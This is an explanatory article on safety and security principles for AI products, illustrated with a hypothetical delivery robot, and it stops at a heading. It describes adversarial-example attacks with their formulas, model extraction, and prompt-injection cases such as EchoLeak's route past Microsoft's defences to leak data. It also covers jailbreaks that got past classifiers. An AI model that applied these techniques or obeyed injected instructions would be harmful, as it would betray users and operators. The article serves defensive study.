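# Safety and security principles for AI products: resisting attack, preventing model extraction and avoiding irreversible physical harm

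## What the principles ask of an AI product

Safety and security principles for AI products describe how a product that contains an AI model should withstand attacks and the failure of its parts. Governments, standards bodies and international organisations publish them for the companies that build and operate such products. Most are advice or voluntary standards, and a few are law.

The principles differ in wording but set out much the same four requirements. A product should resist hostile action. Where resistance is not enough, it should fail gracefully, which means losing function in a planned, limited and recoverable way. Outsiders should not be able to extract its models or the data behind them. And it should not cause irreversible physical harm, such as death or permanent injury. All four rest on the claim that people will rely less on a system's output if they learn that an attacker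 got into it.

To see what these demands involve, suppose a firm sells a delivery robot, a wheeled machine about the size of a shopping trolley that drives along pavements and crosses roads. An onboard classifier sorts objects in the robot's camera images into classes such as pedestrian, car and kerb. A language-model assistant chats with customers, reads the notes they attach to orders and can tell the robot where to wait. Other companies can also pay per query to send images to the classifier or text to the assistant through a cloud interface. For each image, the interface returns a label and a confidence score. The firm has 1,000 robots on the streets, each making 60 road crossings a day, for a total of 60,000 daily crossings.

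### How the documents word the four demands

The principles on resisting attack are firmly worded. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European standard EN 304 223, requires developers and operators to build systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, published online by the European Commission, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is broader and calls for systems that function appropriately in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions.

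None of these provisions sets a numerical threshold for resistance, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. ETSI concedes that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after their operators have applied controls. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) states that nobody will ever be able to assure complete security against adversaries, and that existing defences have significant limitations. So "withstand" can only mean withstanding particular attacks to a particular degree, and for now the maker has to work out which attacks and what degree. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings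 in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

Researchers, AI developers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 extended the demand to AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks through software tools with little supervision. One of their ten principles is "adversarial resilience", the capacity to withstand, detect and recover from attacks that exploit what the agent can do. Under this principle, the developer of the underlying model tests it before release, the builder of the agent attacks it in trials and keeps doing so, and the deployer tests the particular tools and connections in use. If the delivery firm buys its language model from a supplier, it has the builder's and deployer's duties. It can't meet them by pointing to the supplier's tests, because those tests didn't cover the robot.

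The NCSC gives the most practical advice on graceful failure. It tells designers to ask what would happen to the whole system if the machine-learning component failed, and how anyone would notice, since the model cannot be relied on to detect its own errors. It recommends restricting the model with simpler components, such as explicit if-then rules, but acknowledges that this may limit what the model adds. On the robot, such a rule might cut power to the wheels whenever a distance sensor registers something close ahead, however the classifier has labelled it, which means the robot would also stop for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

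The other texts vary in firmness on this point. ETSI requires ("shall") a tested recovery plan but only recommends ("should") being able to restore a known good state, which is the plan's purpose. Article 15 is looser still, since makers "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans. The OECD wants mechanisms, as appropriate, for overriding, repairing or safely decommissioning a system that risks causing undue harm.

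ETSI sets the most concrete requirements for protecting models and data. Developers must put proportionate protections around confidential training data and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. If they offer outsiders a query interface, they must also apply controls against attacks through it. For example, they can cap how fast a customer sends queries, which slows any attempt to reverse engineer the model. This clause covers the delivery firm's cloud business. The NCSC adds a reason unrelated to lost sales, which is that attackers usually begin with reconnaissance, and details of a model's architecture, performance or training data help them design an attack that works. Because shared findings and responsible disclosure improve everyone's security, the NCSC asks firms to review such details before release rather than publish nothing. Article 15 lists "confidentiality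 attacks" among its threats, while the OECD principle has no clause on model theft.

The principles are least specific about avoiding irreversible physical harm. The OECD comes closest to addressing it. It says AI systems should not pose unreasonable safety risks, including risks to physical security, and refers readers to consumer protection law for the meaning of "unreasonable". The NCSC asks designers to identify harm done "virtually, physically and reputationally". Neither provision distinguishes harm that can be undone from harm that can't. The Singapore group does address irreversibility in a separate principle, which says people must always be able to pause, stop or reverse an agent, partly because some of its actions may be irreversible. Standards for machinery and vehicles cover physical harm in much more depth than any of the AI documents.

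The OECD calls work on safety and security "critical to fostering trust in AI", and the NCSC lists lower user confidence and reputational damage among the consequences of a compromise. Both present the link between safety, security and trust as obvious. It is plausible, but neither supports it with measurements.

### Which of them bind a company

The OECD principle is part of a Recommendation, which carries political weight with governments but puts no legal duty on companies. The NCSC's text is guidance, and the NCSC says it is neither a checklist nor a framework for grading systems. The Singapore principles are also voluntary. ETSI adopted its standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any standards that conflict with it. This gives the standard standing across Europe without making it law, though customers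 may well write it into their contracts.

The AI Act binds companies directly, but Article 15 does not yet apply to anyone. High-risk systems come in two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, and an AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by one of them, such as a toy or a medical device. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the compliance date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The main reason, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. A type of system that is lawfully on the market before its compliance date is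 exempt until the maker significantly changes the design. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The rules for the delivery robot depend on how it is classified. Its camera classifier looks like a safety component, because the amended definition includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety. But if the robot counts as machinery, Article 15 will not apply to it directly. The European Union moved its Machinery Regulation into a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly, and instructed the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The firm can therefore expect the substance of Article 15 to reach it through machinery law, in wording chosen by the Commission.

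The assistant is harder to classify. Cooley reads the new definition as excluding functions that only assist users, if their failure poses no risk to health or safety. A chatbot that answers questions about late parcels fits that description, but one that tells a robot where to stand may not, because it could put the robot in a cycle lane.

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has imposed cybersecurity obligations on the makers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as carrying systemic risk. A firm that only buys access to such a model does not have these obligations. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that meets its essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity covers those requirements.

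### Safety and security

Safety here concerns harm that arises without an attacker, such as from a worn brake, low sun in the lens or a child in an unusual costume. Security concerns harm that someone causes on purpose. Article 15 covers errors and faults in its fourth paragraph and hostile third parties in its fifth. The OECD stresses the link between safety and security, using the example of connected cars and home appliances, where poor digital security can endanger people nearby.

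A calculation for the robot shows why good safety results do not carry over to security. Suppose long trials show that once in ten million crossings, the classifier misses a pedestrian and no other sensor catches the mistake. At 60,000 crossings a day, the fleet would produce one such miss about every 167 days. The firm would want to lower that rate, but it could at least plan for it.

Suppose somebody discovers that a certain printed pattern on a pedestrian's jacket produces the same miss nearly every time. If 40 robots a day use one crossing, a person wearing that jacket can trigger up to 40 misses there in a day, more than would occur there by chance in 18 years. The classifier has not changed and the trials were honest, but they measured how often the failure occurs on ordinary streets. The firm can learn almost nothing from that frequency about what someone looking for the failure can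 find.

A robot can also be secure but unsafe. Even if no attacker can compromise it, it can still hit someone if glare blinds its camera and nothing else detects people in its path. The two aims can also conflict. Any passer-by should be able to stop the robot in an emergency by pressing a large red button, but the same button lets anyone halt a delivery and take their time opening the lid. A firm that assigns safety and security to separate teams, each with its own checklist, may not discover this conflict until the robots are on the street.

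### Attackers, access and what is at stake

A defence can only be judged against a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. ETSI requires developers and operators to analyse the threats to their systems, and recommends that the analysis cover attacks specific to AI. For the delivery firm, one threat model might describe a teenager with a printer who wants to make the robot swerve, and another a competitor with a paid account and a budget for a million queries. Readers can learn very little from a claim that the product blocks 99% of attacks unless the firm specifies which attackers it means.

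The attacker's access is the part of a threat model that most affects how hard an attack is. A white-box attacker can read the model's internals, including its weights, and use them to calculate which change to an input will do the most damage. A black-box attacker, such as the competitor with the paid account, can only send inputs and see the outputs. A thief who takes a robot home has the hardware that runs the classifier, which can amount to white-box access unless the firm has protected the stored weights.

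White-box and black-box attacks are not fully separate. The NCSC describes transfer attacks, in which the attacker develops an attack on a surrogate, a model similar to the target, and then uses it on the target. This tends to work better the more closely the two models resemble each other. If the firm built its classifier on a public model and mentioned this in a brochure, an attacker can download the same public model and develop the attack on it with full white-box access.

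An attack damages one or more of three properties that security engineers have long used. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the model and its data. Integrity means nobody without permission can alter the model, its data or its outputs. Availability means the system works when its users need it. According to the NCSC, all three have already failed in practice in AI systems.

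For a fuller list of attacks, ETSI refers designers to the 2023 edition of a taxonomy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has since issued a 2025 edition. The classes below are those that Article 15 and ETSI's standard name or describe, with the delivery firm as the victim.

| Attack class | What the attacker does | At the delivery firm | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
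| Evasion, using adversarial examples | Alters an input so that a finished model gets it wrong | A printed pattern hides a pedestrian from the classifier | Integrity |
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the training data, sometimes to plant a backdoor that a chosen trigger sets off | Mislabelled street photographs enter the training set | Integrity or availability |
| Model poisoning | Tampers with a pre-trained component that others build on | A downloaded base model arrives with a backdoor | Integrity or availability |
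| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that a language model reads | An order note sends the robot to another address | Integrity, sometimes confidentiality |
| Model extraction | Recovers a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it | A competitor copies the classifier through the cloud interface | Confidentiality |
| Model inversion and membership inference | Works out facts about the training data from the model's outputs | Someone learns that a photograph of their neighbour's doorstep was in the training set | Confidentiality |

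An attacker can combine several of these attacks. Someone who wants the jacket pattern but has never handled a robot could buy access to the cloud interface, extract a rough copy of the classifier, and use it to search for the pattern at home. In the firm's accounts, the attacker would appear as a new customer. If the firm's threat model treats lost licence fees as the worst outcome of an attack on the interface, it omits the risk that an extracted copy could lead to physical harm at a road crossing.

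## Inputs altered to make a model err

An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian from the delivery robot is looking for an adversarial example, an altered input that the model gets wrong. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers and digital edits to the pixel values in a file. The edits can be too small for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each pixel value in a photograph by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, which changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time.

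### Why small changes suffice

Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the model has 1,000 inputs, the weights have an average size of 0.1, and the attacker may shift each input by at most 0.01. The attacker raises inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so every shift raises the score. Each shift adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 on average, so the 1,000 shifts together add 1.0. Even a small photograph has thousands of pixel values, each of which can be an input. With 10,000 inputs and the same limit on each, the score would rise by 10.

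Random changes of the same size do far less. If the attacker chose the direction of each shift by coin toss, most of the shifts would cancel out and the score would typically move by only about 0.03. So a classifier can classify grainy photographs well and still fail against an attacker. Training on random noise doesn't help much. Networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on noisy images of handwritten digits still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits, about the same as a network without that training.

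Later evidence weakens Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for their argument to apply. They based the claim on the fact that designers build networks from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it by counting the linear pieces that a network passes through between an image and its attacked version. A network that was linear around the image would have just one. The count was much higher, and it was higher in the direction of an attack than in random directions. The argument still shows why having many inputs helps an attacker, but it can't be the whole explanation for deep networks.

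### Attacks that follow the gradient

The attack that came out of the linear argument works on deep networks anyway. It uses the gradient, which shows how a small change to each input would affect the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient with the same procedure that developers use in training. The one-step attack is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

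where *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, *θ* the model's weights, *L* the loss and *ε* the largest change allowed to any pixel value. This is the calculation from the linear example, with the gradient in place of the weights. On handwritten digits, with *ε* at a quarter of the full brightness range, Goodfellow and colleagues drove a simple linear classifier to an error rate of 99.9%. A deeper network got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A quarter of the range is not a tiny change, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them.

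The iterated attack, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits to Kurakin and colleagues, takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here *α* is the step size, *S* is the set of allowed changes, and Π moves any pixel value outside the limit back to the nearest allowed value. Researchers call this attack projected gradient descent, or PGD.

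A single run of PGD might miss the worst input within the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested how much that matters in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the losses were nearly the same. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do significantly better.

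### Transfer from one model to another

A black-box attacker can't calculate the target's gradient, but can use a similar model's gradient to alter inputs and then use those inputs on the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make mistakes on the same altered inputs, even when their designs and training data differ.

Transfer attacks, which don't require access to the target model, are usually weaker than white-box attacks, which do, but they can still cause errors. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 46% of images correctly under white-box attack and 64% under transfer attacks.

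Adversarial examples built on another model sometimes work better than those built on the target itself. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist the one-step attack, then attacked it again. Examples built from the classifier's own gradient produced an error rate of 17.9%, while examples built on an older, undefended network produced 19.6%. The gap is small, but a white-box attacker can also use examples from other models, so the best white-box attack must be at least as strong as any transfer attack. The one-step attack evidently missed weaknesses that the training had left in place.

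### Adversarial training and its price

The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner part, the maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change *δ* that does the most damage to image *x*. In the outer part, the developer chooses weights *θ* that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data *D*. In practice the developer can only approximate the inner maximum, usually with PGD, and must repeat this as the weights change. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the usual ten attack steps make each round of training take nine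 times as much compute.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks how well such defences work. It tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and records each model's robust accuracy, the share of attacked images it still classifies correctly. On its best-known track, the attacker may change each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In April 2026 the top model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, correctly classified 93.68% of ordinary images and 73.71% of attacked ones. An undefended model scored 94.78% and 0.0%.

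That is a large gain, but progress on the leaderboard seems to have slowed, as the leading entry dates from 2024. Mądry and colleagues' method scores 44.04% there. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is just 42.66%.

The leader's ordinary accuracy is only about one point below that of the undefended model. This gap understates the accuracy lost to the defence, because the undefended model is far from the best available and the leader had an extra 300 million synthetic training images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended models from RobustBench with undefended ones. Where results were available for an undefended model of exactly the same design, the defended models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Compared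 with the best undefended model of any design, the gaps were 12.0, 29.5 and 17.9 points. The same-design comparison is the fairer measure of the accuracy lost through defensive training, while the comparison with the best model is closer to the choice a buyer faces.

The defence would make mistakes more likely at all 60,000 of the delivery firm's daily crossings and help only at the few where somebody attacks. If attacks are rare, the extra mistakes on ordinary streets could hurt more people than the defence protects.

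More computing power is also unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a range of models and fitted curves to predict how robust accuracy grows with model size, data and computation. The curves level off near 90%, and reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024.

In a small test, people classified no more than about 90% of the attacked images correctly. The attack had altered around a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. Those images are faults in the test, so 90% is a more sensible target than 100%, and the leading model is about 16 points short of it.

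### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training does not prove that a model is robust. If PGD fails to fool a model on some image, a better attack might still succeed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a method with a robustness guarantee that works with any classifier. The method classifies many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label.

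The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the most common label comes up with probability *p*<sub>A</sub> and the runner-up with probability *p*<sub>B</sub>. Then no change to the image smaller than *R* can alter the answer, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28. Their difference is 2.56, and a quarter of that gives a radius of about 0.64.

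The proof works because altering the image moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the label probabilities can't change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that after a change of size *d*, the top label keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − *d*/σ). In the example, a change of 0.3 leaves it with at least 75%. A change of 0.64 lowers this minimum to 50%, the point at which another label could overtake it. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

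A radius of 0.64 covers only small changes to an image. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). An attacker could reach the radius by shifting 1,000 pixel values by about 5 levels out of 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and shifting all of them by 8 levels, as RobustBench allows, makes a change of size 1.74, which the certificate doesn't cover.

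A printed jacket changes the image by an amount much further outside the radius. If its pattern fills a 50-by-50-pixel patch of the robot's camera image and shifts each colour value there by 100 levels, the change has a size of about 34, more than fifty times the radius.

The certificate has other limits. It guarantees that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. It applies to one image at a time, so the firm can't certify the classifier once for every street. Nobody can calculate *p*<sub>A</sub> exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from a sample of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance that a certificate is false. Classifying those copies also takes time, and a robot at a kerb has to decide quickly.

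The noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer at radius 0.5 for 49% of test images, using a classifier with 67% ordinary accuracy. At radius 3.0, the certified share fell to 12% and ordinary accuracy to 44%.

### Why published defences kept failing

Researchers have proposed many other defences, but most of those without a proof later failed against stronger attacks. Often the defence had made the gradient useless to attackers without removing the weakness. Suppose the delivery firm rounds every pixel value to one of a few coarse levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel then usually makes no difference to the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But images that fool the model still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, or use images that fool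 a similar model without the rounding step.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry broke all 13 of the additional published defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They chose the defences for their teaching value, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. It is still a bad result, because the inventors of these defences already knew about the problem and had tried to design attacks against their own work.

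The RobustBench leaderboard has four more recent examples, each of which adds a component to an adversarially trained model. For each, the leaderboard lists a score under the standard AutoAttack and a lower score under an attack tailored to the defence or transferred from the original model.

| Added component | Test images | Original model (%) | With component, standard attack (%) | With component, strongest known attack (%) |
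|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 leader | CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse, on another 2023 model | CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 model | CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

In all four cases, the component seems to help under the standard attack, but the gain disappears under the stronger one, and the combined model ends up slightly worse than the original. Anyone who looked only at the standard scores would pick the wrong model. Bunzel, who uses those scores, names a MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10.

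Researchers have concluded from this history that only an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, properly tests it. A model's score under a fixed attack is at best an upper limit on its robustness, because the next attacker may do better. Even a failed adaptive attack shows only that those attackers failed in the time they had. A supplier who offers the delivery firm a hardened classifier should therefore be able to say who attacked it, for how long, and whether they knew how the defence worked.

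Adaptive attacks take expert work, and each defence needs a different one. The maintainers of RobustBench compromise by accepting only the kinds of model on which a standard attack is fairly reliable. They exclude defences that rely on randomness, for example, because these often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

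A recent claim shows why the restriction matters. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a randomised defence that uses no adversarial training. That is higher than the leaderboard's best, but the figures are not directly comparable. The test used a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over 20 random draws. If 20 draws are too few to cancel out the randomness, the attack underperformed and the score is too high. The result may well hold up, but the history of such claims is a good reason to wait for an independent adaptive attack.

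### Whether the small-change limit is realistic

A common objection to this research is that real attackers don't work under the conditions it assumes. Someone on the pavement can't adjust every pixel in the robot's camera by 8 levels, and anyone who could would already have access to the robot's internal systems. An attacker also wouldn't care about keeping changes small, and would use a loud jacket or an altered road sign if it worked.

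Researchers in the field concede part of this. Mądry and colleagues called broader measures of image similarity an important direction for future work. Bartoldson and colleagues want to replace the current attack rules because those rules allow images that no longer match their labels.

The best reply is that the small-change test is a minimum. An attacker with no restrictions can also make small changes, so a model that fails the test will fail against that attacker too. The test is also precise enough to expose defences that don't work, as the table above illustrates. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* adds that training against small changes has proved useful in other ways, including for resisting kinds of alteration that were not used in training. In some products the attacker does control every pixel. Customers of the delivery firm's cloud interface,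 for example, can edit image files however they like before uploading them.

The reply is a better argument for doing the research than for relying on the scores. A model that fails the small-change test is clearly vulnerable, but one that passes may still miss a pedestrian in a printed jacket. The firm would have to test for that separately, with printed patterns and a real camera.

### Models that take both images and text

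Vision-language models accept images and text together and usually answer in text. The delivery firm would probably use one if it let customers send its assistant photographs of their doorsteps. An attacker could then alter a photograph to change what the assistant writes. This may matter more than a wrong label because the assistant can direct the robot.

Adversarial training is hard to apply to large models, which are already expensive to train without any defence. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ operations to train their leading model on pictures just 32 pixels wide. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 300 works, describes alternatives that need less computation. Some defences adjust the text prompts that accompany an image and make only limited changes to the model's weights. Others check for signs of an attack,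 such as a mismatch between the picture and the text or a suspicious series of queries.

In the survey, Jiang and colleagues find that defences tuned to a fixed set of attacks often perform worse when the attack is new or adaptive, or when it combines images with text. Earlier defences for image classifiers had a similar history. Jiang and colleagues recommend that developers of high-risk systems run adaptive attacks before release, under both white-box and black-box assumptions, and keep measuring the attack success rate once the product is in use. For the firm's assistant, that would mean altering the photograph and the accompanying message together, since a defence that works against either alteration alone may fail against both.

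## Hostile instructions given to language-model products

An attacker can misdirect a language model with a few ordinary sentences, whereas fooling an image classifier usually requires calculating a change to the pixels. This is because the language model receives its instructions in the same form as the material it works on. For example, if someone writes in an order note that all of the day's parcels should go to a different address, a delivery firm's AI assistant might comply.

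In a prompt injection, a third party places text in material the model reads, and the model obeys it as if its user had written it. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to do something its provider's safeguards forbid. The aims usually differ too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) explains that jailbreakers mostly want content that could harm the public, while prompt injectors want to harm particular users, for example by stealing their data, deleting their files or sending emails in their name.

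Here, prompt injection always means an attack by a third party. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), however, uses "direct" prompt injection to mean a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions, which is closer to a jailbreak.

### Why a language model cannot separate instructions from data

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. When a customer asks where their parcel is, the delivery firm's software joins its standing instructions, the customer's question and the order note into one such sequence. The software puts markers between the parts, but the markers are also tokens. The model distinguishes the parts only as well as it has been trained to, and nothing in its design prevents it from treating a sentence in the note as a command.

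Databases have a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for data such as a surname, and badly written software runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. Language models have no reliable equivalent, because a model processes all its input in the same way.

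The delivery firm wouldn't want a complete separation anyway. The assistant should act on a customer's note saying "leave it behind the blue gate" but ignore one asking for the neighbours' parcels as well. Both notes are instructions, so the model has to work out from context what the customer has the right to decide.

### From an email to leaked data

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

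The attack began when an outsider emailed an employee, who didn't have to click on anything. The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as if for a human reader. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, its search function retrieved the email along with internal documents and gave them to the model. The model followed the email's instructions, picked out confidential material and put it into a web address in its answer. The software that displayed the answer automatically contacted that address, sending the material to the attacker.

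Microsoft had defences at several of these points, including a classifier to detect injections, a filter for outside links and limits on which sites the page could contact, but the researchers bypassed each of them.

Every step used an intended Copilot function, such as reading email, searching files or showing links. The leak was possible because one process combined an outsider's text, private data and a way to send data out. The delivery assistant has the same combination if it reads order notes, looks up customers' addresses and sends messages. Removing any one of the three would stop this kind of leak, but each was included because customers find it useful.

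### Training the model to rank its sources

One defence is to teach the model whose instructions take priority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace proposed ranking the developer's instructions first, then the user's, then any text from web pages or software tools. They trained a model on examples in which lower-ranked text conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction and the model should ignore the lower-ranked text. They also included examples without a conflict, in which the model should follow the lower-ranked text. Without these, a model might learn to ignore all lower-ranked text.

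Developers have since moved from training on fixed examples to training against an active attacker, much like adversarial training for image classifiers. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for successful injections, while trying to preserve the models' ability to do legitimate tasks. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's own tests of injections in third-party content, up from 96.23%. It resisted 99.99% of attacks in tests where a user tried to override higher-ranked instructions.

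The failure rate on third-party content therefore fell about eighteen-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, someone who submitted 15 hostile order notes would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one past the model, rising to 88% with 1,000 notes.

Real attempts are not independent, and some attackers are much better than others. Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use software tools or operate a computer. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who studied Astra might do better, because the attacks came from contests held in early 2026, before its release, and nobody had designed them to beat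 it.

OpenAI also filled a simulated message board with instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to elicit the bad behaviour. It probably used GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, to do so, in which case the comparison overstates Astra's improvement.

When a company buys its model, the supplier does the training for this defence, and the model doesn't run any slower. But the buyer can't inspect what the model has learned, and a low failure rate in tests doesn't guarantee that the model will resist hostile instructions in the next note.

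### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A provider can also use separate classifiers to check what goes into the model and what comes out. The best-documented example is Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025). Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, focused on chemical weapons and similar dangers. Language models generated example conversations from the list, including translations and versions disguised in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

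Anthropic tested the classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

People then did better than the machine-written prompts. In a public trial in February 2025, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels of forbidden questions. One of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every question.

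Anthropic's next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), greatly reduced the extra computation and the refusals of ordinary requests. A first check that takes little computation reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates while working, and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier that evaluates the question and answer together. Anthropic reported that the system added about 1% more computation and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Its testers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of attacks.

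OpenAI has adopted a similar technique. According to its *path to astra*, it added activation classifiers for detecting cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes its use of classifiers against customers who collect its models' answers to train rival models.

Suppose the delivery assistant receives 20,000 messages a day. At Anthropic's original refusal rate, the classifiers would block 76 more legitimate messages a day, and at the newer rate about 10 more. If only one of the 20,000 messages is an attack, the newer system would still block about ten more legitimate messages for each attack.

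Classifiers are probably better at catching jailbreaks than prompt injection. Instructions for making a chemical weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can look for the content itself. Prompt injection can cause harm with ordinary text, for example by making an assistant send a customer's address to a stranger. The same address would be harmless if sent to the customer, so a classifier can't detect the leak from the text alone.

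Classifiers also work only if users reach the model through the provider. When a developer publishes a model's weights, making it an open-weight model, anyone can download it and run it without classifiers. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in their report on the Singapore meeting, describe the built-in safeguards of such models as relatively easy to remove. If the delivery firm ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it would have to supply the classifiers itself.

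### Twelve defences tested again

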